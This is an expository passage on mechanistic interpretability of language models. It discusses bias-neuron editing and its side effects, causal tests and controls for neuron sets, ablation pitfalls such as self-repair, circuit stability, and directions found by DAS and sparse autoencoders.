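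StereoSet measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to one that goes against the stereotype. After the edits, BERT's preference fell from 56.9% to 52.8%, and that of the related model RoBERTa fell from 62.5% to 57.4%. The edits barely changed how often the models preferred a sensible sentence to a nonsensical one, which fell from 87.3% to 86.6% in BERT and from 91.7% to 91.4% in RoBERTa. In a separate test, switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect on the gap between groups.

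However, the neurons are specific to particular judgements. For ethnicity, the method found an average of 14.6 neurons in BERT. About 11 of these stayed the same when only the template's wording changed, but on average fewer than one did when the groups or the type of adjective changed. Removing bias in general would therefore require a separate search for each kind of judgement.

Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, adapted this method to newer models and compared it with a version of LAPE. They covered seven kinds of bias, including gender, in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. The models answered questions about two people in situations where the text doesn't give enough information, so the right answer is "unknown". If $a$ is the share of right answers and $b$ is the share of stereotyped answers among those that name a person, the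 bias score is

$$s = (1 - a)(2b - 1)$$

The researchers set the selected neurons to zero and averaged the scores over all languages and kinds of bias:

| Model | Before | Selected by activation | Selected by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

In Llama, changing the neurons selected by gradient reduced the score by 85%, compared with about 20% for those selected by activation. Like the information that probes find, neurons that respond differently to two kinds of text may have little influence on the output. You and your colleagues also select neurons by activation, which may be one reason those neurons have small effects.

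The score alone doesn't show that the model answers better, because an edit that damages the model can also appear to reduce its bias. A model that named one of the two people at random would have $b = 0.5$ and therefore a score of zero, although it never gave the right answer.

### Damage that looks like fairness

In the clearest example of this, Yu and Ananiadou compared several ways to choose 50 of the 483,328 MLP and attention neurons in the original Llama 7B. The StereoSet score in this table combines fairness with a preference for sensible sentences, so higher is better. The WinoGender score measures how differently the model treats paired sentences about men and women, so lower is better.

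| Method | StereoSet | WinoGender | Reading (%) | Arithmetic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.5 | 0.95 | 63.5 | 51.9 |
| Yu and Ananiadou's selection | 61.6 | 0.81 | 63.5 | 52.0 |
| Largest activations | 62.8 | 1.16 | 31.5 | 7.2 |
| Direct and indirect influence on the predicted word | 70.4 | 0.73 | 28.5 | 2.0 |
| Further training, no neurons selected | 65.3 | 0.63 | 55.5 | 54.2 |

The edit in the fourth row scores better on bias than the researchers' own edit, but it leaves the model almost unable to do arithmetic. In Vicuna, a chat model based on Llama, editing the neurons with the largest activations reduced the WinoGender score from 1.16 to 0.13 and arithmetic accuracy to zero.

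Switching off very few neurons can cause this damage. Yu and Ananiadou found two in layer 2 that ranked among the ten most important for gender bias. These neurons are active at the marker that begins every text, before the model has read any words. When the researchers switched off both, reading comprehension accuracy fell from 63.5% to 31.5%, and the model's answer to "3+5=" changed from 8 to 1. Neurons in later layers depend on these two. For example, the activation of a neuron in layer 19 that promotes the word "eight" fell from 3.79 to 0.48.

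Averaging over more examples didn't remove these general neurons from the ranking, because they contribute to almost every prediction. The researchers therefore first shortlisted 150 neurons and excluded those that act mainly at the start marker. They then switched off the candidates one at a time and kept 50, based on how this affected gender bias and arithmetic. Because they used arithmetic to choose the neurons, the stable arithmetic score is weaker evidence than the stable reading score.

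Across five models, this method reduced the WinoGender score by 6% to 19%. The StereoSet score rose by 0.3 to 3.1 points in four of the models and didn't change in Llama 2 7B. In Llama 3 8B, the method lowered the score on a test of science questions by 2.5 points. Further training on 1,000 sentences with the stereotypes reversed reduced bias more in that model, by 33% on WinoGender, but lowered the science score by 6.1 points.

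Intervening on the connections between components also reduces performance on other tasks. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, replaced the signals along the connections most important for bias with signals from an altered prompt. With one type of sentence about professions, gender bias fell by 28.8% in Llama 2, while performance fell by 5.7% on judging grammar and 6.3% on recognising names. In GPT-2 large, gender bias fell by only 2.9%, less than the 6.4% fall in performance on grammar.

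In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) used the same approach to study a preference for "we" over "they". In Llama 3 8B, changing the top 1% of connections reduced the bias by 35.6%, compared with 9.9% for the same number of random connections. But the intervention also severely damaged the model's general use of language, so the researchers don't recommend it as a way to remove bias.

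Strengthening useful neurons instead of switching off harmful ones might avoid this damage. Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, asked models yes/no questions such as whether race influences problem-solving skills. They used integrated gradients to find the MLP neurons that most supported the right answers, then multiplied those neurons' activations by a fixed factor during normal use. As few as 45 questions were enough to select the neurons. On tests of gender, racial and religious bias, the method had a better average rank (2.1) than the seven others tested. It also preserved reasoning better than a method that eliminates bias neurons. The result suggests that a model can identify a stereotype when asked and still give biased answers, and that amplifying the neurons involved in identifying it can reduce that bias.

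### Do the same components matter after further training?

An edit may stop working when developers train the model further. Chandna and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Llama 2 on Shakespeare, which has nothing to do with modern nationalities, and found that the most important connections for nationality bias had changed. When Prama and colleagues also trained models on Shakespeare, 92% of the top connections for positive statements about "we" stayed the same in GPT-2 small, but only 2% did in Llama 2 7B.

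Both studies ranked connections, so the figures don't directly apply to neurons. A ranking can also change a lot when many components have similar scores, even if the model still works in much the same way. Still, a list of bias neurons may not remain valid after the model is updated.

### Why some studies find early layers and others late ones

You et al. found between 41% and 47% of Llama 3.1's gender neurons in the first six of its 32 layers, and between 78% and 91% of Qwen's in the first six of 28. Gamboa et al., who also studied Llama 3.1 8B, found most bias neurons in the deepest layers. Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the researchers selected the neurons.

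The exclusivity score compares texts that differ in words such as "she", "he" and "they", and averages over every token. Neurons in the earliest layers respond mainly to the current word, so they distinguish these texts well. Sentences in InclusiveGender average about 20 tokens, and usually at least two are gendered. A neuron that responds only to those words would be active on about 10% of tokens, just enough to pass the 8% threshold.

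Liu and colleagues compute their gradient-based score, which measures a neuron's influence on the answer, only at the gap where BERT predicts the missing word. Neurons in the last layers affect that prediction directly, whereas the first layers at the gap have received little information from the rest of the sentence. Liu and colleagues found most bias neurons in the last three of BERT's 12 layers, with 55.7% in the last layer. The GPT-2 experiments changed neurons at the profession word instead. Information from that word must pass through later layers to reach the prediction, so this design favours early layers. Jeoung and Diesner used the same design and found that reducing bias in GPT-2 changed neurons most in the first two layers, counting the embeddings as a layer.

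Even within a single model, different selection rules can pick mostly different attention heads. Yu and Ananiadou ranked the heads of Llama 7B in two ways, using the same kind of sentences about gender, and only four heads made the top 20 in both rankings. When they scored heads by their direct contribution to the predicted word, the top 20 were mostly in the upper half of the model, but when they switched off each head and measured the change in bias, the top 20 were spread across all layers.

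But the location of bias neurons also depends on the model, not only on the selection rule. Liu and colleagues applied the same rule and templates to RoBERTa and to FairBERTa, a version trained on text with more balanced descriptions of people. The average number of bias neurons was similar, at 10.4 in RoBERTa and 10.1 in FairBERTa, but the proportion in the first two layers was 2.9% in RoBERTa and 26.0% in FairBERTa. Liu and colleagues suggest that FairBERTa is less biased because fewer of these neurons are close to the output, though they didn't test this by moving or changing neurons in particular layers.

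## What shows that the chosen set, and not just any set, causes the behaviour?

No single test can show that the chosen set, and not just any set, causes the behaviour. Researchers need evidence that changing only that set changes the behaviour, that the behaviour depends on the set, and that changing comparable sets doesn't have the same effect. A set can pass several of these tests and still carry no information about what the researchers were studying.

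In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected MLP neurons to zero reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on ten new questions. But replacing their values with those from other capital questions barely changed the gap. A typical neuron in the group had a value of about 2.5 and varied by only about 0.12 between questions. The score gap depends on these neurons being active, but there is no sign that they carry information about which capital is correct.

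### Necessity and sufficiency

A set is necessary if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if changing the set alone produces the behaviour. A set can have one property without the other. Suppose neurons P and Q are both 1 after a plural subject and 0 after a singular one. If the network produces a plural verb when at least one of them is 1, the set containing only P is sufficient but not necessary. If the network produces a plural verb only when both are 1, that set is necessary but not sufficient.

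| Plural verb needs | Neurons changed | "The key" with plural values | "The keys" with singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| P or Q | P | plural verb | still plural verb |
| P or Q | P and Q | plural verb | singular verb |
| P and Q | P | still singular verb | singular verb |
| P and Q | P and Q | plural verb | singular verb |

In the first network, P alone is sufficient for the plural verb but not necessary, because Q can also produce it. In the second, P is necessary but not sufficient. The two cases are reversed for the singular verb, so a claim of sufficiency should always specify the direction of the change.

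Testing in both directions also guards against rewarding a model that always prefers one form. Yao and colleagues count a pair of sentences as correct only if the model chooses "is" after "The key" and "are" after "The keys". A model that always preferred "is" would score 0% on this test, but 50% if each sentence were scored separately.

Some researchers define sufficiency more strictly, requiring the set to produce the behaviour while everything outside it is ablated. A set that can flip the verb when the rest of the model works normally may fail this test, because it relies on other components to process the sentence or turn its signal into a word.

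A set can pass both tests without being small. The set of all neurons at the subject would pass, even though thousands of them have nothing to do with grammatical number. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) therefore treats minimality, the absence of irrelevant parts, as a separate requirement.

### What each control rules out

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Random sets of the same size | changing that many neurons always has this effect |
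| Random sets from the same layers | neurons in those layers generally have large effects |
| Random sets with equally large activations | the effect comes from the size of the change |
| Same neurons, values from similar texts | the neurons must be on but carry nothing specific |
| Model with random weights | the architecture or the method produces the result |
| Shuffled labels | the selection method finds a pattern in noise |
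| New sentences | the neurons scored well by luck |
| New templates | the neurons respond to particular wording |
| Unrelated tasks | the intervention damages the model in general |

A random set with the same number of neurons in each layer as the chosen set can give a very different comparison from one drawn from the whole model. Of the roughly 384 neurons that matched the full gender effect in GPT-2 small, about 219 were in the embeddings or the first layer. A random set of 384 from the whole model would have only about 59 there, so if that set had a smaller effect, the reason might just be that neurons in those two layers matter more at the word "nurse".

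Activation size matters most when researchers set neurons to zero, because zeroing a neuron with a value of 5 changes the computation far more than zeroing one with a value of 0.1. When researchers use counterfactual values instead, the comparison set should match the chosen set in how much each neuron's value changes.

Networks with random weights are a useful control because methods can find apparent explanations in them, even with causal analyses, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations, and the standard statistics of the time found brain regions that predicted social emotions. Repeating the analysis on GPT-2 with random weights would expose results that follow from the design, such as the full effect of replacing the embedding of "nurse".

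The chosen neurons need to be tested on new sentences because selection favours neurons that scored high by chance. If none of GPT-2 small's 9,984 neurons had any effect and their measured scores were pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the top 96 would still average about 2.7 on the sentences used to select them, but about zero on new ones.

A failure on new templates is harder to interpret. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that differently worded prompts for the same task tend to activate different circuits, which are sets of components and the connections between them. A set of neurons that works for only one template may still cause the behaviour in those sentences, but the claim should then cover only that wording.

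Testing a set on unrelated tasks helps identify neurons that the whole model depends on, such as the two Llama neurons that affected both gender bias and arithmetic. For subject-verb agreement, it also helps to test a related task, such as choosing between "its" and "their", because a set that changes both the verb and the pronoun probably represents grammatical number in general.

### How strong is a win over random sets?

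A chosen set that is no better than random will still beat a single random set half the time. Its probability of beating all of 100 random sets is 1 in 101.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the chosen circuit beats at most 90% of random circuits. To reject it at the usual 5% level, the chosen circuit must beat at least 96 of 100 randomly drawn circuits.

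They also designed three stricter tests that don't use random circuits of the same size:

- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit should be as likely to outperform the full model as the reverse.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing a random connection that was added to the circuit.

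Researchers ran three tests on six known circuits. The two circuits that had been built into a model passed all three. Of the four discovered in trained models, one from a toy model passed two tests, another from a toy model passed one, and the two from GPT-2 small passed none.

The two GPT-2 circuits reproduced GPT-2's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from one circuit and a fifth from the other with little effect. Beating random sets is therefore an easy test, since most random sets lack something the task needs.

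### How the replacement value can create or hide an effect

Setting a neuron to zero can change the output even through parts of the model that don't respond to that neuron in particular. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the list of numbers by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the size of the whole list. Ablating a component usually makes the list smaller, so the model divides by a smaller factor $S'$ and everything left in the list counts for more. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the effect on a word's score $s$ when nothing else responds to the ablation:

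$$\Delta s = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) s + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d$$

Here $\Delta d$ is the change in the component's own contribution. Suppose the word's score is 15, the component contributes 0.25, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the component changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.25 = +0.045. The word becomes slightly more likely even though the removed component contributed positively to its score.

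Rushing and Nanda measured the factor for one attention head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of words where the head contributed most. Zeroing the head's output reduced the factor on all of these words, replacing the output with its average reduced the factor on 98.75% of them, and replacing it with values from unrelated texts reduced the factor on 90.66%. No common ablation method avoids the problem, though zeroing can change the factor most. One remedy is to hold the factor at its original value during the ablation.

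Another weakness of mean ablation is that it relies on the average being a normal state for the model. The average can be normal for each neuron separately but not for the set. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two neurons whose joint values always lie on a circle. For example, four texts might give (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Their average is (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which no text produces.

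Counterfactual values come from a real text, so each one is normal for its neuron. This assumes that the two texts differ only in the property under study. A second experiment by Yavuz shows how to check this. It used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to their values from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Across three models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while changing random neurons never did.

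But values from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the right answer's lead by 85% to 92%, about half the effect of the matching values. So part of the matching values' effect came from disturbing the original answer, and only the rest came from supplying "Simba". To run the same check for agreement, one could replace the values for "key" with those for "lock". Both words are singular, so the verb should not change. For gender bias, one could replace the values for "nurse" with those for another profession with the same stereotype.

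The choice of replacement value can reverse a comparison. Shi and colleagues found that replacing everything in GPT-2 small with counterfactual values did less harm than replacing only the chosen circuit, but this didn't happen with zeros. Sets of neurons and heads have shown the same pattern, because some components outside the set counteract the behaviour.

### When a real cause shows no effect

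Ablating components one at a time systematically misses causes, as Mueller shows with an example. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and it breaks. Either rock would have broken it without the other, so by the usual counterfactual test, neither caused the break. Philosophers call this overdetermination. They call it preemption if Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. The backup heads in GPT-2 are a case of preemption.

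McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made the best-known measurement of such compensation in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts about facts. They first calculated each layer's direct contribution to the score of the most likely next word. They then replaced the layer's output with values from other prompts and measured how far the score fell. The fall was usually much smaller than the direct contribution, although they had expected it to be at least as large. A later attention layer increased its own contribution, and late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the leading word lowered it less. When the replaced output came from a middle layer, these responses restored about 70% of the loss. Ablating a middle layer that contributed 10 to the score would therefore lower the score by only about 3.

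Rushing and Nanda found similar compensation when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. The compensation was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They roughly estimated that the change in the scaling factor alone made up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution. Some compensation may therefore be a side effect of the ablation.

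Adding a small fixed group of compensating neurons to the set would not solve the problem, because the neurons that compensate change with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, each neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on no more than 16% of the words examined.

Some of what looks like repair after ablation also happens in normal runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the running sum. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added, and the size of the correction depended on the size of that addition. If a layer adds 10 and the next removes 7, ablating the first also removes the correction, so the output falls by 3. This fall correctly measures the layer's net influence in the normal run, whereas with a true backup the fall underestimates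 what the layer normally does. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, so measurements from GPT-2 may be a poor guide to newer models in this respect.

Mueller recommends testing components both by removing a signal where it is present and by adding it where it is absent. Adding the signal would reveal both P and Q in the network where either is enough. Researchers can find backups by ablating the known components and searching again. They can also hold all later components at their original values, which prevents them from compensating but leaves out any influence that normally passes through them. All three methods can miss redundant groups that work only in combination.

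Mueller argues that missing some causes would bias our picture of what models do, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. An ablation that leaves the behaviour unchanged is therefore weak evidence that a set of neurons is irrelevant, while a successful insertion of counterfactual values is fairly strong evidence that the set can affect the output.

Testing each link in a causal chain separately doesn't replace testing the whole chain. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking ensured survival, but the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive. Likewise, one neuron can affect a second, and the second can affect the verb, without the first having any effect on the verb.

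### Can several sets pass the same tests?

In small networks, researchers can check every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or". They found 85 circuits that each gave the right answer on every input with the rest of the network removed. They also counted each circuit's possible explanations, meaning ways to read its neurons as steps in a logical calculation, and found an average of about 536 per circuit. The median total across all the circuits in a network rose from 38 explanations with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

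Language models can also contain different circuits that perform the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, trained masks over the connections in GPT-2, with a penalty for connections that an earlier mask had used. For the indirect object task, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each reached 100% accuracy with all other connections set to zero. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either circuit, about twice the 46 that two random circuits of these sizes would share. For determiner–noun agreement, two circuits with an overlap of 5.8% reached 100% and 96.2% accuracy.

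Chen and colleagues' figures leave room for doubt about their conclusion that several mechanisms are active side by side in normal operation. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, although the remainder still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the other components prevent the second circuit from working. The second circuit can do the task alone, but this doesn't show that it does so in the full model, because training a mask may assemble a working circuit from parts that normally do something else.

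Yavuz tested alternatives inside the normal model and at the level of neurons. A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could measure them all. In the two-step questions, the smallest subset that changed the model's preference had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too.

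The alternatives were more common when the model only slightly preferred the right answer. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer's score led by less than 4, and in 4 of 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data, but there is reason to expect the pattern, since a small change is enough to flip a slight preference and many subsets can produce one. A study that counts flipped verbs or pronouns should therefore also report how strongly the model preferred the original word.

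Evidence is mixed on whether different circuits perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different circuits in Pythia models were interchangeable. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), circuits produced by varying seven analysis choices were not. The results may differ because the first study varied the input texts and the second varied the method of analysis.

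Whether it matters that other sets of neurons might have the same effect depends on the purpose. One working set is enough to make a model write "she" instead of "he". Removing a bias by switching neurons off requires finding every set that can produce it. Saying where the model stores grammatical number requires showing that no other set would do.

### Would the same search find the same set again?

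Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when the data change. They made 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and ran the circuit search again on each. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the number found in at least one of them. The average was 0.561 across three models and three tasks, one of which was subject–verb agreement. Two circuits of equal size with this score share about 72% of their connections. The average was 0.790 with newly generated prompts and 0.799 with rephrased ones.

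The researchers suggest 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable, which for two sets of equal size means sharing about 89% of their members. The sets of grammar neurons that Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected from separate halves of their data shared 63% to 95% of their members, so only some would qualify.

The selection is unstable partly because a component's effect differs between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was often about half its average. Using 100 prompts would reduce the uncertainty to about 5% of the average, but many components have similar averages, so even small errors can change which ones are selected. With gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

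A stable circuit can still fail to reproduce the full model's output. In a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama, the agreement circuits stayed fairly similar when Méloux and colleagues changed the scoring method, but their output differed from the full model's on 73% to 76% of the sentences.

### The smallest group of tests that supports a claim

1. Select the neurons on one group of sentences and run every test on new sentences with different words and templates.
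2. Run the original text with the set at its counterfactual values, and report how much of the total effect this reproduces. Compare the size of the set with the smallest one that must work by design, such as the embedding of the edited word.
3. Run the edited text with the set held at its original values. If the output still changes almost as much as before, other neurons can carry the effect.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with at least 100 random sets from the same layers, matched for how far their activations move.
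5. Repeat step 2 with values from a text that leaves the relevant property unchanged, such as "lock" for "key". Then test whether the set also affects a different choice that depends on the same words.

Step 2 tests whether the set is sufficient and step 3 whether it is necessary, without replacing activations with zeros or averages. A set that passes step 2 but fails step 3 is one of several routes, like P in the network where either neuron is enough. If a set passes all five steps, that is good evidence that the change in the text affects the output through those neurons.

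Even then, another set might pass the same tests. To claim that only these neurons can produce the effect, researchers would also need to exclude them, search again and find no other set that works. The claim would still be provisional, because no practical search can try every set.

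## Would directions across many neurons serve better than sets of neurons?

Directions serve better than sets of neurons where a model spreads a concept over many coordinates, as it can in its layer outputs. Inside the MLPs, this advantage may disappear. About 200 MLP neurons account for nearly all of subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, roughly the same as the number of features needed when researchers train a separate network to find them. Directions can also be misleading, because a search that can combine neurons in any way may find a combination that changes the verb even though the model doesn't normally use it.

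### Why one neuron may respond to several things

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A model can store more features than it has neurons if it gives each feature its own direction and lets the directions overlap. For example, three features can fit into two neurons:

| Feature present | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | 1 | 0 |
| Question | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| French | −0.5 | −0.87 |

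A later layer computes a score for each feature by multiplying the two neurons' values by the numbers in that feature's row and adding the results. A question scores 1 for "question" and −0.5 for each of the other two features, and a nonlinear function can turn the negative scores into zeros. The model can therefore tell the three features apart, even though A responds to all of them and B to two. But overwriting A to change the grammatical number also changes the text's scores for "question" and "French".

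Superposition works best for features that rarely occur together. A French question would put the neurons at (−1, 0), where "question" and "French" each score only 0.5.

### How much of a concept a set carries over

Even two concepts in two neurons cause difficulties if their directions don't line up with the neurons. In the earlier example, a model stored gender as A + B and formality as A − B, so each concept's direction was at 45 degrees to both axes. "Nurse" was at (−1, −1) and "man" at (1, 1). Suppose the informal word "bloke" is at (0, 2). We want to raise the gender value of "nurse" from −2 to 2 and leave its formality at 0.

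| What takes its new value | Gender, formality with "man" | Gender, formality with "bloke" |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0, 2 | −1, 1 |
| Neuron B | 0, −2 | 1, −3 |
| Both neurons | 2, 0 | 2, −2 |
| Only the gender direction | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

With "man", as before, changing either neuron alone transfers only half of the gender difference and alters formality, while changing both transfers all of it and leaves formality unchanged. But with "bloke", changing both also makes "nurse" informal. Only moving along the gender direction gives the right result for both words.

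The same calculation works for any number of neurons. Let $v$ be the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, and suppose that two texts differ only in this concept. Overwriting the neurons in a set $S$ carries over a share $s$ of the difference and also moves the activations at right angles to the concept by a distance $d$, measured as a fraction of the original difference:

$$s = \sum_{i \in S} v_i^2, \qquad d = \sqrt{s(1-s)}$$

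If a concept is spread evenly over 1,000 neurons, any 100 of them transfer 10% of it and cause a disturbance of 30%. But if one neuron accounts for 90% of the sum of squares, it transfers 90% of the concept with the same disturbance. So the strength of the objection depends on how widely the model spreads the concept.

### Learning a direction from its effect

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for the direction with the strongest effect on the output:

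1. Choose a layer and a position in the text, and start with a random direction $v$ of length 1.
2. Run the model on the original and edited texts to get the activations $h$ and $h'$. Change the original activation only along $v$:

$$\hat{h} = h + \big((h' - h) \cdot v\big)\, v$$

3. Let the rest of the model run and record the probability of the word that fits the edited text.
4. Adjust $v$ by gradient descent to raise this probability, keeping the model's weights fixed. Repeat with other pairs of texts.

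To learn several directions at once, DAS learns a rotation $R$ of the whole activation vector. It rotates both vectors, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back. If $m$ marks the swapped coordinates with 1 and the rest with 0, then

$$\hat{h} = R^{\top}\big(m \odot R h' + (1-m) \odot R h\big)$$

Swapping a set of neurons is the special case of this method in which $R$ doesn't rotate the axes. The best rotation must therefore do at least as well on the training examples as the best set of the same number of neurons, so a better training score isn't evidence that the model uses the direction.

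In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) tested DAS on 29 grammatical tasks in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared it with a linear probe's direction and with the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text. They trained on 400 examples per task and tested on 100 others. Their score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the swap multiplies the ratio of the new word's probability to the original word's, so a score of 5 means a factor of about 148. They took the largest effect at any position in each layer, then averaged over the layers.

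The table shows results for gender and subject–verb agreement in the largest model. Each cell gives the effect followed by the "selectivity", which is explained below.

| Example | DAS | Probe | Difference in averages | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane walked because *she* | 4.18 / 3.15 | 3.58 / 4.08 | 1.37 / 1.99 | 3.81 / 4.20 |
| The guards that hated the manager *are* | 5.23 / 3.84 | 4.42 / 5.91 | 3.56 / 4.71 | 4.68 / 6.34 |
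| The guards that the customers hated *are* | 5.82 / 4.40 | 6.16 / 8.22 | 4.31 / 5.67 | 5.55 / 7.42 |
| The guards behind the managers *are* | 4.93 / 3.58 | 4.16 / 5.83 | 3.44 / 4.76 | 4.56 / 6.28 |

Changing a single learned direction had a slightly larger effect than replacing the whole vector of 4,096 numbers, while random directions scored about 0.01. This is good evidence that one direction can carry gender or grammatical number. However, the gender task uses names such as "John" and "Jane", so it doesn't test stereotypes about professions.

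Changing a single direction is also a larger intervention than changing a single neuron, because it can change all 4,096 values at once and the search can give each of them its own weight. To find out how much of the effect comes from this flexibility, the researchers replaced the target words with unrelated ones. In the gender task, for example, "dog" replaced "he" and "give" replaced "she". Selectivity is the effect on the real words minus the effect on these arbitrary ones. It can exceed the effect on the real words if the swap moves the arbitrary words the opposite way.

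DAS was less selective than the probe on all four tasks. Averaged over all 29 tasks, it had nearly three times the probe's effect (9.95 compared with 3.42) but lower selectivity (2.48 compared with 3.79). In Pythia-1B, DAS found effects even before the model had learned anything. Some of its large effects therefore come from its search for a direction, which can make a model produce words unrelated to the concept.

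*CausalGym* did not test sets of neurons, so it doesn't show how many neurons would have matched these directions.

### Can a direction work if the model doesn't use it?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how a direction can control the output without being part of the model's normal mechanism. The direction combines two parts:

- a disconnected part, which differs between the two texts but has no effect on anything later in the model;
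- a dormant part, which could change the output but has the same value for both texts.

Suppose that $x$ is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. Three neurons have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the model prefers a plural verb if

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

is positive. Neuron 1 is disconnected, neuron 2 is dormant, and neuron 3 does the work. For a singular subject, the values are (−1, 0, −1) and $y = -1$. If we swap in the plural value along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the values become (0, 1, −1), and $y = 2 - 1 = 1$. The verb becomes plural although neuron 3 still has its singular value. The difference in neuron 1 has pushed neuron 2 to a value that it never takes in a normal run.

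Sets of neurons avoid this error. If we give neurons 1 and 2 their plural values, the verb stays the same, because neuron 1 has no influence and neuron 2 doesn't change. Only sets that include neuron 3 change the verb.

Few neurons in a real model are completely disconnected, but many combinations of them are. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but only 768 output coordinates, so the neurons' values can change along at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting the output. Makelov and colleagues argue that the illusion is likely in any MLP that lies between two components that communicate about the concept. They found an example in the indirect object task, where DAS appeared to find a name's position encoded in an MLP that contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction that does represent this information in the normal mechanism, and they consider searches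 in the layer outputs less prone to the illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They showed that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition of an illusion. They also argued that the illusions found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

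The definition raises a difficulty because, as Makelov and colleagues point out, one can also describe the illusion as two signals that normally cancel out, of which the intervention changes only one. In the example, the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ contributes $+x$ to $y$, and the direction $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ contributes $-x$. Sets of neurons can also separate opposing signals. In mBERT, the best set had a large effect on agreement, while all the neurons together had almost none. A model may really contain opposing signals, so cancellation alone can't show that a direction is illusory.

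A useful check is to replace the component's whole activation. If this has almost no effect but changing one direction inside it has a large effect, the direction needs further evidence, such as a trace of which earlier components write to it and which later ones read from it. The gender and agreement directions in *CausalGym* look fairly safe by this standard, because they came from layer outputs and their effects were close to those of replacing the whole vector.

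### Learning features without choosing a behaviour

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns many directions at once from ordinary text, without being told which behaviour to look for. Researchers train one for each kind of activation vector:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and collect its activation vectors $x$.
2. Turn each vector into a much longer list of feature values, $f = g(Wx + c)$, where $g$ sets negative numbers to zero.
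3. Rebuild the vector by adding up one fixed direction $v_i$ per feature, each multiplied by its value:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i v_i + b$$

4. Adjust all the weights to make the rebuilt vector accurate while keeping the feature values small, which leaves most of them at zero:

$$\text{Loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Researchers intervene on a feature by changing $f_i$ to its value on the edited text, which moves the activation along $v_i$. The rebuilt vector is never exact, so they add the error back to keep the rest of the activation unchanged.

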